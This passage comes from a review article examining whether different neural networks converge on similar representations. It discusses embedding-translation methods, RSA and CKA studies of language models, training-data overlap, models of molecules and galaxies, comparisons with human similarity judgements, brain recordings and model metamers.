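4. Apply the rotation, pair each passage with its new neighbours, and fit again, many times over.

This method used 60,000 passages and identified the correct one 96 to 100 per cent of the time, though for one pair of models it sometimes found a worse solution that was about 90 per cent accurate. It ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had taken one to seven days on a graphics processor.

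This result is better evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's success because the map is simpler. Vec2vec's networks can distort one cloud of embeddings to fit another, but a rotation preserves the cloud's shape, so the two clouds must already have had similar shapes. Dar's final map averages several rotations, which allows a little stretching. The first step also uses only the arrangement of 20 broad clusters.

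However, the match is less exact than one might expect from the accuracy. After Dar's translation, with the models' average vectors removed, the average cosine similarity between a vector and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, unrelated vectors tend to be almost perpendicular, so a vector 60 degrees away can be much closer than any of the other 8,191. Translation can therefore identify a passage even if distances differ considerably between the two models, as was also the case in the analyses of images and text.

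Both methods also need the two sets of passages to cover similar subjects. If one set contained recipes and the other contracts, the clusters in one would have no counterparts in the other. The five main models are all small and have the same purpose. With CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as captions, vec2vec's accuracy on text ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

### Near and distant sentences

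Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, studied how detailed the agreement between language models is. They compared 16 models, from BERT to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. Neighbour scores and RSA scores are on different scales, so comparing them can't show whether two models agree more about nearby sentences or distant ones. Wu and Khosla therefore adapted RSA to measure both.

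Neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all the distances as usual but uses only some of the pairs in the correlation. It uses a pair of sentences if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. As k increases, it uses more pairs, and when it uses all of them it is the same as ordinary RSA.

On 10,000 sentences from the web, the score was about 0.10 for the nearest 50 neighbours, 0.31 for the nearest 2,000 and 0.53 for all pairs. The models' representations were much more alike in their broad layout than in their arrangement of similar sentences.

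The selection rule exaggerates the difference because it admits pairs that are close in one model and far apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. Two unrelated models would get a negative score, so 0.10 represents more agreement than it seems to. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern with weights that decline smoothly with distance in both models, which avoids this problem. But nearby pairs still vary less in distance, and correlations tend to fall when the values vary less. Scoring two training runs of the same model would show how much of the drop comes from the measure.

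Wu and Khosla compared levels of agreement within pairs of models, but did not test whether those levels rise as models improve. Their finding of weaker agreement on neighbours is therefore compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement on neighbours rises more reliably with model ability than global agreement does.

### Paraphrase, grammar and nonsense

Randomly sampled web sentences differ in topic, vocabulary and grammar at once, so a score computed on them doesn't show which of these the models represent similarly. Wu and Khosla had a language model write groups of 50 sentences that shared one property, with 150 groups for each property, and then measured ordinary RSA within each group.

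| Sentences compared | RSA |
|---|---|
| Varied sentences | 0.48 |
| Same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Same meaning (paraphrases) | 0.50 |
| Same surrounding context | 0.46 |
| Same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| Same grammatical form | 0.33 |

All 50 paraphrases describe the same situation, so the agreement between models must reflect something else, such as wording, style or length. This is surprising if agreement reflects a shared understanding of the world. Agreement was lowest when the grammar was fixed and the meaning varied.

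In another test, one model read the original sentences and the other read paraphrases of them. RSA fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44. When the second model read the same words in random order, RSA fell to 0.22. The models' agreement seems to reflect the sentences' meaning, or their wording when only the wording varies.

The shared structure is less sensitive to who did what to whom. Wu and Khosla compared one model's distances between intact sentences with the other model's distances between intact and altered sentences, such as one where the doctor advises the president instead of the president advising the doctor. Such swaps hardly changed the agreement, and neither did changes to embedded clauses or to the order of two sentences. Changes like replacing "nobody is riding the bicycle" with "a person is riding the bicycle" had a much larger effect, reducing RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

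Part of the contrast may come from vocabulary, because removing a negation changes the words in a sentence, while swapping the doctor and the president only reorders them. Wu and Khosla think more than vocabulary is involved, because the effect of negation grows through the middle layers. They also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which may blur the roles. But scrambling a sentence still had a large effect, so averaging did not completely erase word order.

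A final test removed meaning and grammar in turn, this time giving both models the same text. RSA was highest for intact sentences and about 0.48 when a single word was replaced with an invented one. It was 0.38 for lists of real words in random order, 0.34 for "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Well over half of the agreement thus survived the loss of both meaning and grammar. This may partly reflect spelling and length, because the invented words had the same lengths as the words they replaced and similar letter patterns.

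### Similar representations, different answers

Two models that represent a sentence in very similar ways may still do different things with it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 14 language models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and checked the main result on two models with 70 and 72 billion. The problems came in equal numbers from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC Challenge (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question and compared them using CKA.

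Average CKA was higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). The neighbour score was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved (0.645 against 0.584). CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906), so similar representations don't guarantee similar answers.

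The effect of difficulty is less general than it appears from the averages. CKA was higher for hard problems than for easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in questions about misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. As a post hoc explanation, Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

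Another problem is that Usama and Chang did not calibrate CKA for width. By the formula for idealised random data, two unrelated networks of width 2,048 would score about 0.91 on 201 problems, the number in the hard group. The chance level is lower for real networks but higher for smaller groups of problems, which could distort comparisons within each benchmark. Group size can't explain everything, though, because in a check with four models trained only to predict text, the hard group had a higher CKA than the easy one despite being larger.

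The result is also only indirect evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues predict that better models will align more with one another, not that models will align more on easier questions. A model can represent a question well and still fail to answer it.

#### Early and late layers

For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers.

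The size of the drop is unclear, because another analysis in the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Models from different families also divide text into different tokens. Because late layers prepare the choice of the next token, they could diverge even if the models reasoned in the same way.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier trained on one model could predict whether another model's answers were correct. It was right 66 per cent of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier used changed 1.5 per cent of answers in the first test and 5.5 per cent in a larger one. The researchers infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But the classifier may only have detected that a question was hard, and there is no reason to expect a model's answer to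 depend on that. The experiment doesn't compare the models' reasoning steps, so it can't rule out that they share some.

#### Untrained networks

Across all 800 problems, untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Width probably inflated the CKA for untrained networks, but it can't explain why their neighbour score was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. A likely reason is that an untrained transformer still mixes the vectors of the tokens it receives, so two questions that share many words get similar vectors in any such network. This could also help explain why lists of invented words produced so much agreement.

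Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart. However, training could reduce agreement about wording while increasing agreement about content, and a single score would not separate the two effects. The baseline similarity between untrained networks also depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares displacements in representation space, reports almost none.

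### Overlapping training data

Researchers often call the models in such comparisons independently trained, but this only means that their designs, training procedures and selection of data differ. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, computer code, books and Wikipedia. Full independence is unattainable for models of this size. Two models might therefore place "dragon" near "serpent" because their training data included the same pages.

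Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested how overlap in training data affects the similarity of representations. They trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. The pairs included image models and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly all settings, representations became more similar as the overlap increased.

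In one experiment, all networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but their tasks overlapped to different degrees. One network might learn to name the shape and another the digit, or both might learn to name shape, digit and colour. More similar tasks led to more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both tasks and data overlapped. For the language models, a different task meant a different body of text, so only the experiment with pictures separates the effect of the task from that of the data.

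Sharing training examples therefore has its own effect. But even the networks with no examples in common were trained on passages from the same collection, so the design used by Li and colleagues isolates the effect of training on the same passages but doesn't test the effect of training on the same kind of passage.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 language models of the same design, each with 310 million parameters. They trained some only on English and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. They compared pairs of models trained on the same English documents and pairs trained on entirely different ones.

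To compare two models, the researchers rotated one model's representation to fit the other's, using 3,000 common English words. They measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red to white. A model that has also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model does. They subtracted the average difference between English-only models that had started from different random values, so a result of zero means the two models differ no more than separate training runs usually do.

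The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four set-ups). When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with shared documents and 0.18 with separate ones. When both were trained for the same number of steps, it was 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with separate ones. Using separate documents therefore did not consistently increase the differences, as it should have if shared documents were what kept the models similar.

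None of the four set-ups fully isolates the effect of the second language. The bilingual model either trained for twice as long as the monolingual model on the same amount of English, or trained for equally long on half as much English. Replacing the second language with more varied English or computer code would show whether any additional material has the same effect. The models were also small and trained on at most about 100 million tokens, so the differences might shrink with more training.

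Mukherjee and colleagues provide some evidence that the mixture of text matters more than the individual documents. If that holds for large models, removing every shared page from two training sets would do little to make the models independent, because the remaining pages would still come from the same kinds of writers describing the same kinds of things.

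## Models of molecules, materials, proteins and galaxies

Language models all learn from human writing, so researchers have also looked for convergence in scientific models trained on the positions of atoms, the sequences of proteins or the light of galaxies. These data depend less on human description. Scientific models are also useful test cases because scientists can independently calculate or measure many properties of the objects being modeled and check whether the models represent them.

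### Fifty-nine models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). More than half are machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are functions that give the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. Developers fit these functions to energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations (*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, 2026).

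Several other models take SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). The rest are protein models, which take sequences or three-dimensional structures, and general language models. The count is slightly inflated because it includes three language models three times each, with different prompts or input formats.

The structures came from five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
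|---|---|
| QM9 | About 134,000 small organic molecules |
| OMol25 | Over 100 million molecules, many of them large or containing metals |
| OMat24 | Over 118 million inorganic materials, including unstable arrangements |
| sAlex | Inorganic crystals in stable arrangements |
| RCSB | Over 200,000 protein and other biological structures from experiments |

Edamadaka and colleagues sampled 50,000 structures from each dataset and recorded each model's last hidden layer. If a model produced one vector per atom, they averaged them. Their main measure was the version of CKA that counts only near neighbours, with k = 25. They also used distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances, and two measures of information and complexity.

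On QM9, models that read SMILES strings aligned with models that read atomic coordinates. The scores were lower than within either modality, but higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between images and text. They were probably this high because a SMILES string leaves out very little about a molecule. It specifies the bonds between atoms, and the molecules in QM9 are close to their lowest-energy shapes, which depend mostly on those bonds. Strings and structures therefore match nearly one-to-one, as the mathematical argument for convergence requires.

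The general language models also aligned with the string models when they were given SMILES. But their representations were close to noise when they were given the same molecules as lists of atomic coordinates, because they couldn't use the information in that form.

Alignment between protein sequences and protein structures was nearly twice as strong as the best result for strings and coordinates. This is less surprising given that none of the structure models learned from shape alone. Two of them, ESM3 and ProstT5, accept both kinds of input and also appear among the sequence models. The other two, ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, learned to predict a protein's sequence from its structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* also raises the problem that a protein's 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 may be close evolutionary relatives, with similar sequences and shapes. Models could agree on these similarities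 without having learned anything deeper in common about how proteins fold.

### Convergence with accuracy

To test for convergence, Edamadaka and colleagues compared each interatomic potential's accuracy with its alignment to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. They measured accuracy on 1,000 materials from OMat24. The models' training data came from simulations with different reference energies, so they first fitted a linear function that predicts energy from the number of atoms of each element. They then subtracted its predictions and compared the remaining energies, which depend mainly on how the atoms are arranged.

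Models with smaller errors aligned more closely with UMA Medium. Training data could explain this, because UMA Medium was trained on OMat24. Other models trained on that dataset would tend to be both more accurate on it and more similar to UMA, whether or not accuracy itself makes models alike. But the trend also appeared within families of models, and differences in training data can't explain it within a family trained on one dataset. Larger members of a family may also have higher alignment scores by chance, however, and *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that Edamadaka and colleagues didn't correct for chance.

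The trend was similar on QM9, except that MACE-OFF, a potential trained on small organic molecules, was among the most accurate models but aligned only weakly with the others. The researchers suggest that it has learned a representation that works for small molecules but transfers poorly, and note that the best-aligned model, Orb V3, does much better on a more varied chemical benchmark. This explanation is plausible, but without such a benchmark it would be circular to treat weak alignment as a sign of poor generalisation.

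They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each representation, the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. The estimates were similar across models, at about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25. This is weak evidence of a common representation, because unrelated representations can have the same dimension. For example, a city map and a chart of people's heights and weights are both two-dimensional.

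### Agreement by shared failure

High agreement can also come from ignorance. If ten people who can't read Chinese had to sort a pile of Chinese newspaper articles, they might all go by length and the number of photographs, and so agree closely. Ten people who can read Chinese might agree less, because they could also sort by subject, tone or importance.

Something similar seems to happen when models receive unfamiliar structures. Most of the interatomic potentials had trained on materials like those in OMat24, but most had not trained on anything like the large molecules in OMol25. On OMat24, accurate models aligned with one another, while inaccurate ones differed from them and from each other. On OMol25, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained much the same information. This reverses the "Anna Karenina" scenario, because the unsuccessful networks are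 the ones that are alike. Usama and Chang found that language models' representations were also more similar on problems that few of the models solved.

To compare what the representations contain, the researchers used information imbalance, the measure based on how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other. For N structures, it is:

Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) · average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

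With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 25,000 gives 1, the score for unrelated representations, and an average rank of 500 gives 0.02.

Unlike the other measures, this one is asymmetric, so it can show that one representation contains the information in another but not the reverse. Suppose A represents both the size and the charge of a molecule, while B represents only its size. Neighbours in A are alike in both respects, so they are also close in B, and Δ(A → B) is small. But neighbours in B may have quite different charges, so they can be far apart in A, and Δ(B → A) is larger.

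For inaccurate models on OMat24, the imbalance was high in both directions, so each model had information that the other lacked. On OMol25, it was low in both directions for most pairs. This alone shows only that the two models in a pair have the same information, which could be everything relevant or almost nothing. Combined with the models' errors, it is evidence of a shared failure. Edamadaka and colleagues show that an Orb V3 model, for example, predicts energies much less accurately on OMol25 than on OMat24.

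A more direct test would use UMA, which was trained on OMol25 as well as on materials. If the other models lack information about these molecules, a molecule's neighbours in UMA's representation should predict its neighbours in theirs better than the reverse.

The agreement on OMol25 was also mostly coarse. Distance correlation was higher there than on OMat24, but agreement on close neighbours was lower. The models might, for example, separate large molecules from small ones in the same way but differ in which large molecules they place closest together.

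Unfamiliar structures don't always have this effect. QM9 was also unfamiliar to the materials models, but their alignment on it rose with accuracy, and the representations of models trained on different datasets often contained different information. Perhaps the collapse depends on how far the new structures are from the training data, or on their size and complexity. Testing the same models on molecules of gradually increasing size would help separate these possibilities.

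### Designs, simulations and symmetries

Models might still agree on familiar structures because of something other than matter itself. Shared design is the easiest explanation to check, because some models have the same design but different training data. On OMat24, training data mattered more than design. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model, which have different designs, were more alike when both had trained on OMat24 than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. On OMol25, however, models clustered by design. Shared design is therefore a good explanation for agreement on unfamiliar structures but a poor one for familiar structures.

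Shared simulation methods are a more serious concern. Nearly all the training labels for the potentials come from density functional theory, which makes quantum calculations practical by approximating how electrons affect one another. Most of the materials models were trained on data from versions of one approximation, PBE. On its own, PBE misses most of the weak attraction between distant molecules. Networks trained on PBE energies could all learn this error, so their predictions could agree perfectly and still be wrong.

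The accuracy scores wouldn't reveal this, because they also measure how closely a model matches simulated energies. The convergence that Edamadaka and colleagues found may therefore be towards density functional theory as much as towards the real behaviour of matter. MACE-OFF, the accurate model that didn't align, was trained on labels from a different approximation, but also on different molecules, so its case doesn't show which difference matters. One could find out by training the same network on the same structures with labels from two approximations, then comparing both versions with experimental measurements.

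Simulations can't explain all of the agreement. The string models learned from the notation alone, without simulated energies, and still aligned with the potentials. The structures in RCSB come from experiments rather than simulations.

Agreement due to symmetry is harder to classify as either an artefact or a discovery. Rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy, and many potentials are designed to respect this. If two of them agree for that reason, they agree about something true, but their designers supplied it. Orb V3 has no built-in rotational symmetry, but one version, called conservative, is penalized during training when its predictions change with rotation. That version aligned strongly with models that have the symmetry built in, such as MACE and EqV2, while a version without the penalty aligned weakly with them.

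Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that training can replace built-in symmetry. But the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two versions also produce forces differently. The conservative one derives them from the energy, and the other predicts them separately.

Even the strong alignment between Orb V3 and MACE is disputed. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between neighbours in Orb V3 models and in models such as MACE. They compared single atoms within crystals, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in each structure. An average probably reflects which elements are present more than how they are arranged, and models could easily agree on which elements are present. Comparing different arrangements of the same atoms would remove this source of agreement.

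### Checking representations against known quantities

All of these alternatives are possible because the evidence only compares models with each other. Testing the models against a physical quantity obtained without them is a different kind of check, because all of them can fail it. If every network sorted galaxies by the amount of noise in their images, the networks would have high alignment scores, but researchers couldn't use their representations to predict the galaxies' masses.

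Such a check usually uses a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the quantity from the representation. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) uses probes to recover the electric charge of atoms and the strength of their bonds from MACE's representations. The direction along which these representations vary most also tracks charge. This suggests that MACE learned two standard chemical concepts from learning to predict energies and forces. But these charges and bond strengths also come from quantum calculations, so the check is not independent of simulation.

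Astronomy offers a more independent test. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models with 15 million to 28 billion parameters. AstroPT had learned from pictures of galaxies and Specformer from spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. The other nine families had learned mainly from everyday pictures, video or text. The training data therefore still reflect human choices, although the test objects do not.

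The researchers compared observations of the same galaxies by different instruments. They paired images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope, with each of three other datasets: images from the Legacy Survey, which is also ground-based (102,000 galaxies); infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (1,670); and spectra from the DESI instrument (18,600).

For a separate set of 45,000 galaxies, they trained probes to predict three quantities that astronomers already use:

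- redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance
- the total mass of its stars
- its rate of star formation relative to that mass

Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation between size and performance of 0.51 for Webb pictures and 0.59 for HSC. The largest version of V-JEPA 2, a video model not trained on galaxies, predicted stellar mass from Webb pictures about as well as the largest AstroPT, which was trained on them (R² of 0.81 and 0.80). Star formation was harder to predict, and no model exceeded an R² of 0.46 on the Webb pictures. As expected from the physics, Webb's infrared pictures were better for predicting stellar mass, which is mostly in long-lived stars that shine at those wavelengths, and HSC's were better for star formation.

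Astronomers estimated the three quantities used as the standard by fitting model galaxies to brightness measurements taken through many filters, partly with the same telescopes. A network that preserves a galaxy's brightness, colour and apparent size might therefore do fairly well without representing anything about its physics. Running the probes on untrained networks would show how much performance depends on learning.

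Borrell and colleagues also found that the directions for the three quantities had similar relations to one another in all the models. For example, the directions for mass and redshift were positively related, partly because telescopes can detect only bright, and therefore massive, galaxies at great distances. The probes were trained on labels that already contain this correlation, so similar relations between their directions are weak evidence that the models organise galaxies in the same way.

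### Do better models agree more about galaxies?

Borrell and colleagues then tested whether models agree more when they do better on the physical quantities. They measured agreement by ten nearest neighbours and by CKA, and corrected both for chance with the shuffling method of Gröger and colleagues. Within families, models of adjacent size shared more neighbours when the larger one did better, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.72. Models that did better also shared more neighbours on average with models from other families, although this correlation was lower (0.43 to 0.46). CKA showed no such trend in either test. The researchers take this as support for the Aristotelian hypothesis that models converge on neighbours rather than on overall geometry.

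The comparison between spectra and pictures is the most ambitious, because the two have almost no surface features in common and Specformer learned only from spectra. Borrell and colleagues call the result direct evidence that the convergence comes from astrophysics. The overlap was small, with a galaxy's spectrum and picture sharing 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of their ten neighbours, or about one neighbour for every seven to twenty galaxies. That is still at least ten times the chance level of about 0.05 per cent.

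It is less certain whether this agreement rises with physical accuracy. It did not rise consistently across model families. The largest V-JEPA 2 recovered physical properties from HSC images more accurately than the smallest ViT, an image classifier, but shared fewer neighbours with the spectra (0.89 against 1.02 per cent). The reported trend appears after subtracting each family's average, and it depends heavily on PaliGemma, a family that combines an image encoder with a language model. The largest PaliGemma model recovered physical properties less accurately than the two smaller ones, and its overlap with the spectra was less than half of theirs.

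Without PaliGemma, the slope of the trend between pictures and spectra in the published scores falls from 4.5 to about 1.5 and is no longer statistically significant. The trend between HSC and Webb pictures still holds without PaliGemma. The evidence that better models agree more is therefore fairly good for pictures from two telescopes but weak for pictures and spectra.

Borrell and colleagues also tested whether physical content contributes to agreement. In 21 pairs of image models, they removed the three directions the probes had found. Neighbour agreement fell by 7 per cent on average and CKA by 21 per cent, whereas removing three random directions raised neighbour agreement by 7 per cent and left CKA unchanged. So the physical directions do contribute, although most of the agreement remained without them. However, three random directions out of hundreds usually carry little of the variation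 in a representation, so a fairer control would be to remove three non-physical directions with as much variance as the physical ones.

DINOv3, a family of image models, did not fit the pattern, and the researchers excluded it from the tests that related agreement to physical accuracy. Alignment rose with model size in 74 per cent of comparisons without DINOv3, 62 per cent with it, and 33 per cent for DINOv3 alone. The smaller DINOv3 models are students, trained to imitate one large teacher. From the smallest student to the largest, agreement with the teacher on HSC pictures rose from 25 to 29 per cent, while average agreement with the other families fell from 24 to 15 per cent. The larger students still recovered the physical quantities at least as well as the smallest one did.

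## Image models and human perception

For galaxies and molecules, researchers can check networks against measured physical properties. For everyday photographs, they can also compare networks with people, who can view the same pictures. If networks are converging on the structure of the visible world, and people have learned that structure too, better networks should become more similar to people as well as to one another. But networks could also converge on a way of organising pictures that no person shares.

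### The odd one out

Psychologists often study similarity by showing someone three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Given a dog, a fish and a fire engine, most people would presumably pick the fire engine because they consider the two animals most alike. A network's answer is the same if its vectors for the dog and the fish are the most similar pair. Random guessing would match a person's answer one time in three.

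Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this task to find the level of detail at which image models and people agree. They collected new human judgements on three kinds of triplet and tested models trained by classification, by self-supervision or on captions. They later retrained the models on simulated human judgements.

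| Triplets | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Items within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models did best at the boundaries between categories, which is close to what an image classifier learns to detect. Muttenthaler and colleagues emphasise the poor results on broadly different categories. They argue that models represent closely related things well but don't capture more abstract relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. In one classifier, lizards were represented as similar to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

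This description does not fit every model as well as it fits the classifier. The classifier matched people's choices among items from broadly different categories only 36 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Its training rewarded it for telling dogs, fish and fire engines apart, but not for placing dogs closer to fish than to fire engines. The self-supervised model DINOv2 reached 57 per cent, less than 5 points below the agreement among people. On items within one category, it was 8 points below. DINOv2 was also the main image model in the comparisons with language models, which may be partly why those comparisons found so much agreement on broad layout.

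Greater size and training on text didn't close the gap. Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image models, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) breaks similarity judgements down into separate dimensions to find the properties behind such choices. Some dimensions are visual, such as colour or shape, and others are semantic, such as being an animal. People relied mostly on semantic dimensions, while the networks relied mostly on visual ones. A direct comparison found that many of the network dimensions only approximated human ones, although they had looked easy to interpret and seemed to match. A person and a network can therefore both pick the fire engine, the person because it isn't alive and the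 network because it is red.

### Retraining on human judgements

People have judged too few triplets to train a large network directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the available judgements to build a teacher:

1. Take a large image model and fit an affine map to its vectors, so that its choices and its uncertainty match human judgements on a set of object pictures called THINGS.
2. Use the teacher to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters, and draw triplets in which two pictures usually come from a closer group than the third.
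3. Record how similar the teacher represents the pictures in each triplet to be.
4. Train other image models to reproduce these similarities.

The teacher matched human choices on THINGS 61.7 per cent of the time. The highest achievable score was about 66.7 per cent, because people disagree with one another. The student models improved most on broadly different categories, as the table shows. Their scores there exceeded the level of agreement among people, because the researchers scored them against the majority's answer, which individuals often disagree with.

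The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people were. Before retraining, a model's uncertainty about broadly different categories was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer (correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5.

Models with different training objectives had dissimilar representations before retraining and much more similar ones afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this convergence to the human hierarchy of concepts, but the retrained models also shared a teacher model, which would probably have made them more alike even if it had organised pictures by brightness. The result shows that networks can acquire a human-like organisation, though the models' earlier differences suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it.

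Retraining the models to organise images more as people do also improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when they had to learn new categories from a single example of each. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains do not necessarily show that the human arrangement is closer to the truth, because people also defined the categories in these tests, which gives an advantage to any model that groups things as people do.

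### Brain recordings

Choices show only the outcome of perception, so neuroscientists also compare models with recordings of the brain. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which use an encoding model. For an encoding model, a person in the scanner reads, listens or watches, and a network processes the same material. Researchers then fit a linear function that predicts the brain's responses from the network's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is called the brain score.

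The review applies the Platonic hypothesis to brains. If larger models approach an accurate representation of reality, and brains already have one, larger models should have higher brain scores. Most of the evidence concerns language. Antonello and others found that scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Two other studies also found an advantage for larger models.

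But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear function more variables to fit with. This resembles the width problem that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA. When Lin and others controlled for it by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and others found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, came close to the highest brain scores of models trained on billions. Predicting text more accurately did not raise the scores further.

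López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the hypothesis, but acknowledge that size doesn't fully explain the alignment. The evidence is stronger for resemblance than for convergence. Merlin and Toneva, for example, found that some alignment remained in the brain's language regions after they controlled for individual words and for how well the models predicted the next word. It is much less certain that this resemblance grows as models improve, given what Lin and others found when they controlled for width.

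For pictures, the review mainly compares model types rather than sizes. Models trained on both images and text predicted people's brain responses to natural scenes better than models trained on images alone. In a study of film clips, Small and others found this advantage in brain regions for language and social understanding but not in visual areas. Training on text may therefore bring a model closer to what people understand from a picture but not to how they see it. This would fit the finding that people rely more on semantic dimensions and image models more on visual ones.

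### Model metamers

Similarity judgements and brain recordings both depend on the material that researchers choose, usually natural pictures, speech or text. Two systems could agree on all of it and still differ in their invariances, which are the changes to an input that don't affect a system's response. For example, a network that recognises dogs has to treat a dog facing left and a dog facing right as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, devised a way to test whether people share a network's invariances.

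The term "metamer" comes from research on colour. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the light-sensitive cells of the eye. A model metamer is an artificial input that has nearly the same effect on a network as a natural one:

1. Give the network a photograph and record the activations at one stage.
2. Give it a picture of random noise and measure how far the activations at that stage differ from the recorded ones.
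3. Keep the network fixed and change the pixels slightly to reduce the difference. Repeat until the activations almost match.

Every later stage then matches too, because it receives only what the matched stage passes on. The network also gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that got the same label and whose activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of random pairs of photographs match each other.

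If people ignore the same things as the network, they should recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog. About twenty people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They recognised metamers from early stages, which still looked much like the photographs, but did worse with those from each later stage. Their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks classified the same images as reliably as real photographs.

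Three of the first five networks were among the top four in a ranking of how well models predict brain responses. Five more, trained on larger datasets, had the same problem. So did self-supervised networks, networks trained to rely less on texture, and networks that recognise spoken words.

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier for people to recognise, although they were still harder to recognise than photographs. This method exposes a network to pixel changes too small for people to see that nevertheless alter its answer, and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. The networks that resisted adversarial changes best did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers, so something else about the training must be responsible.

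How often people recognised a network's metamers had no significant correlation with the network's ability to handle unusual images, such as line drawings (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). It also had no significant correlation with how well the network predicted brain responses, after correction for multiple tests. A network can therefore predict brain responses well and still have invariances that people don't have.

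### Can other networks recognise them?

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks usually failed to recognise metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that the networks had not converged on a shared, non-human way of seeing. For example, they generally didn't recognise metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, a standard network. Across 219 stages of the visual models, recognition by people correlated strongly with recognition by other networks.

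Some of this correlation comes from depth. Metamers from early stages resemble the original photograph, so they are easy to recognise, while metamers from late stages often resemble noise. But adversarial training made metamers from networks of the same design more recognisable to both people and other networks, which depth can't explain. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the non-human invariances are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

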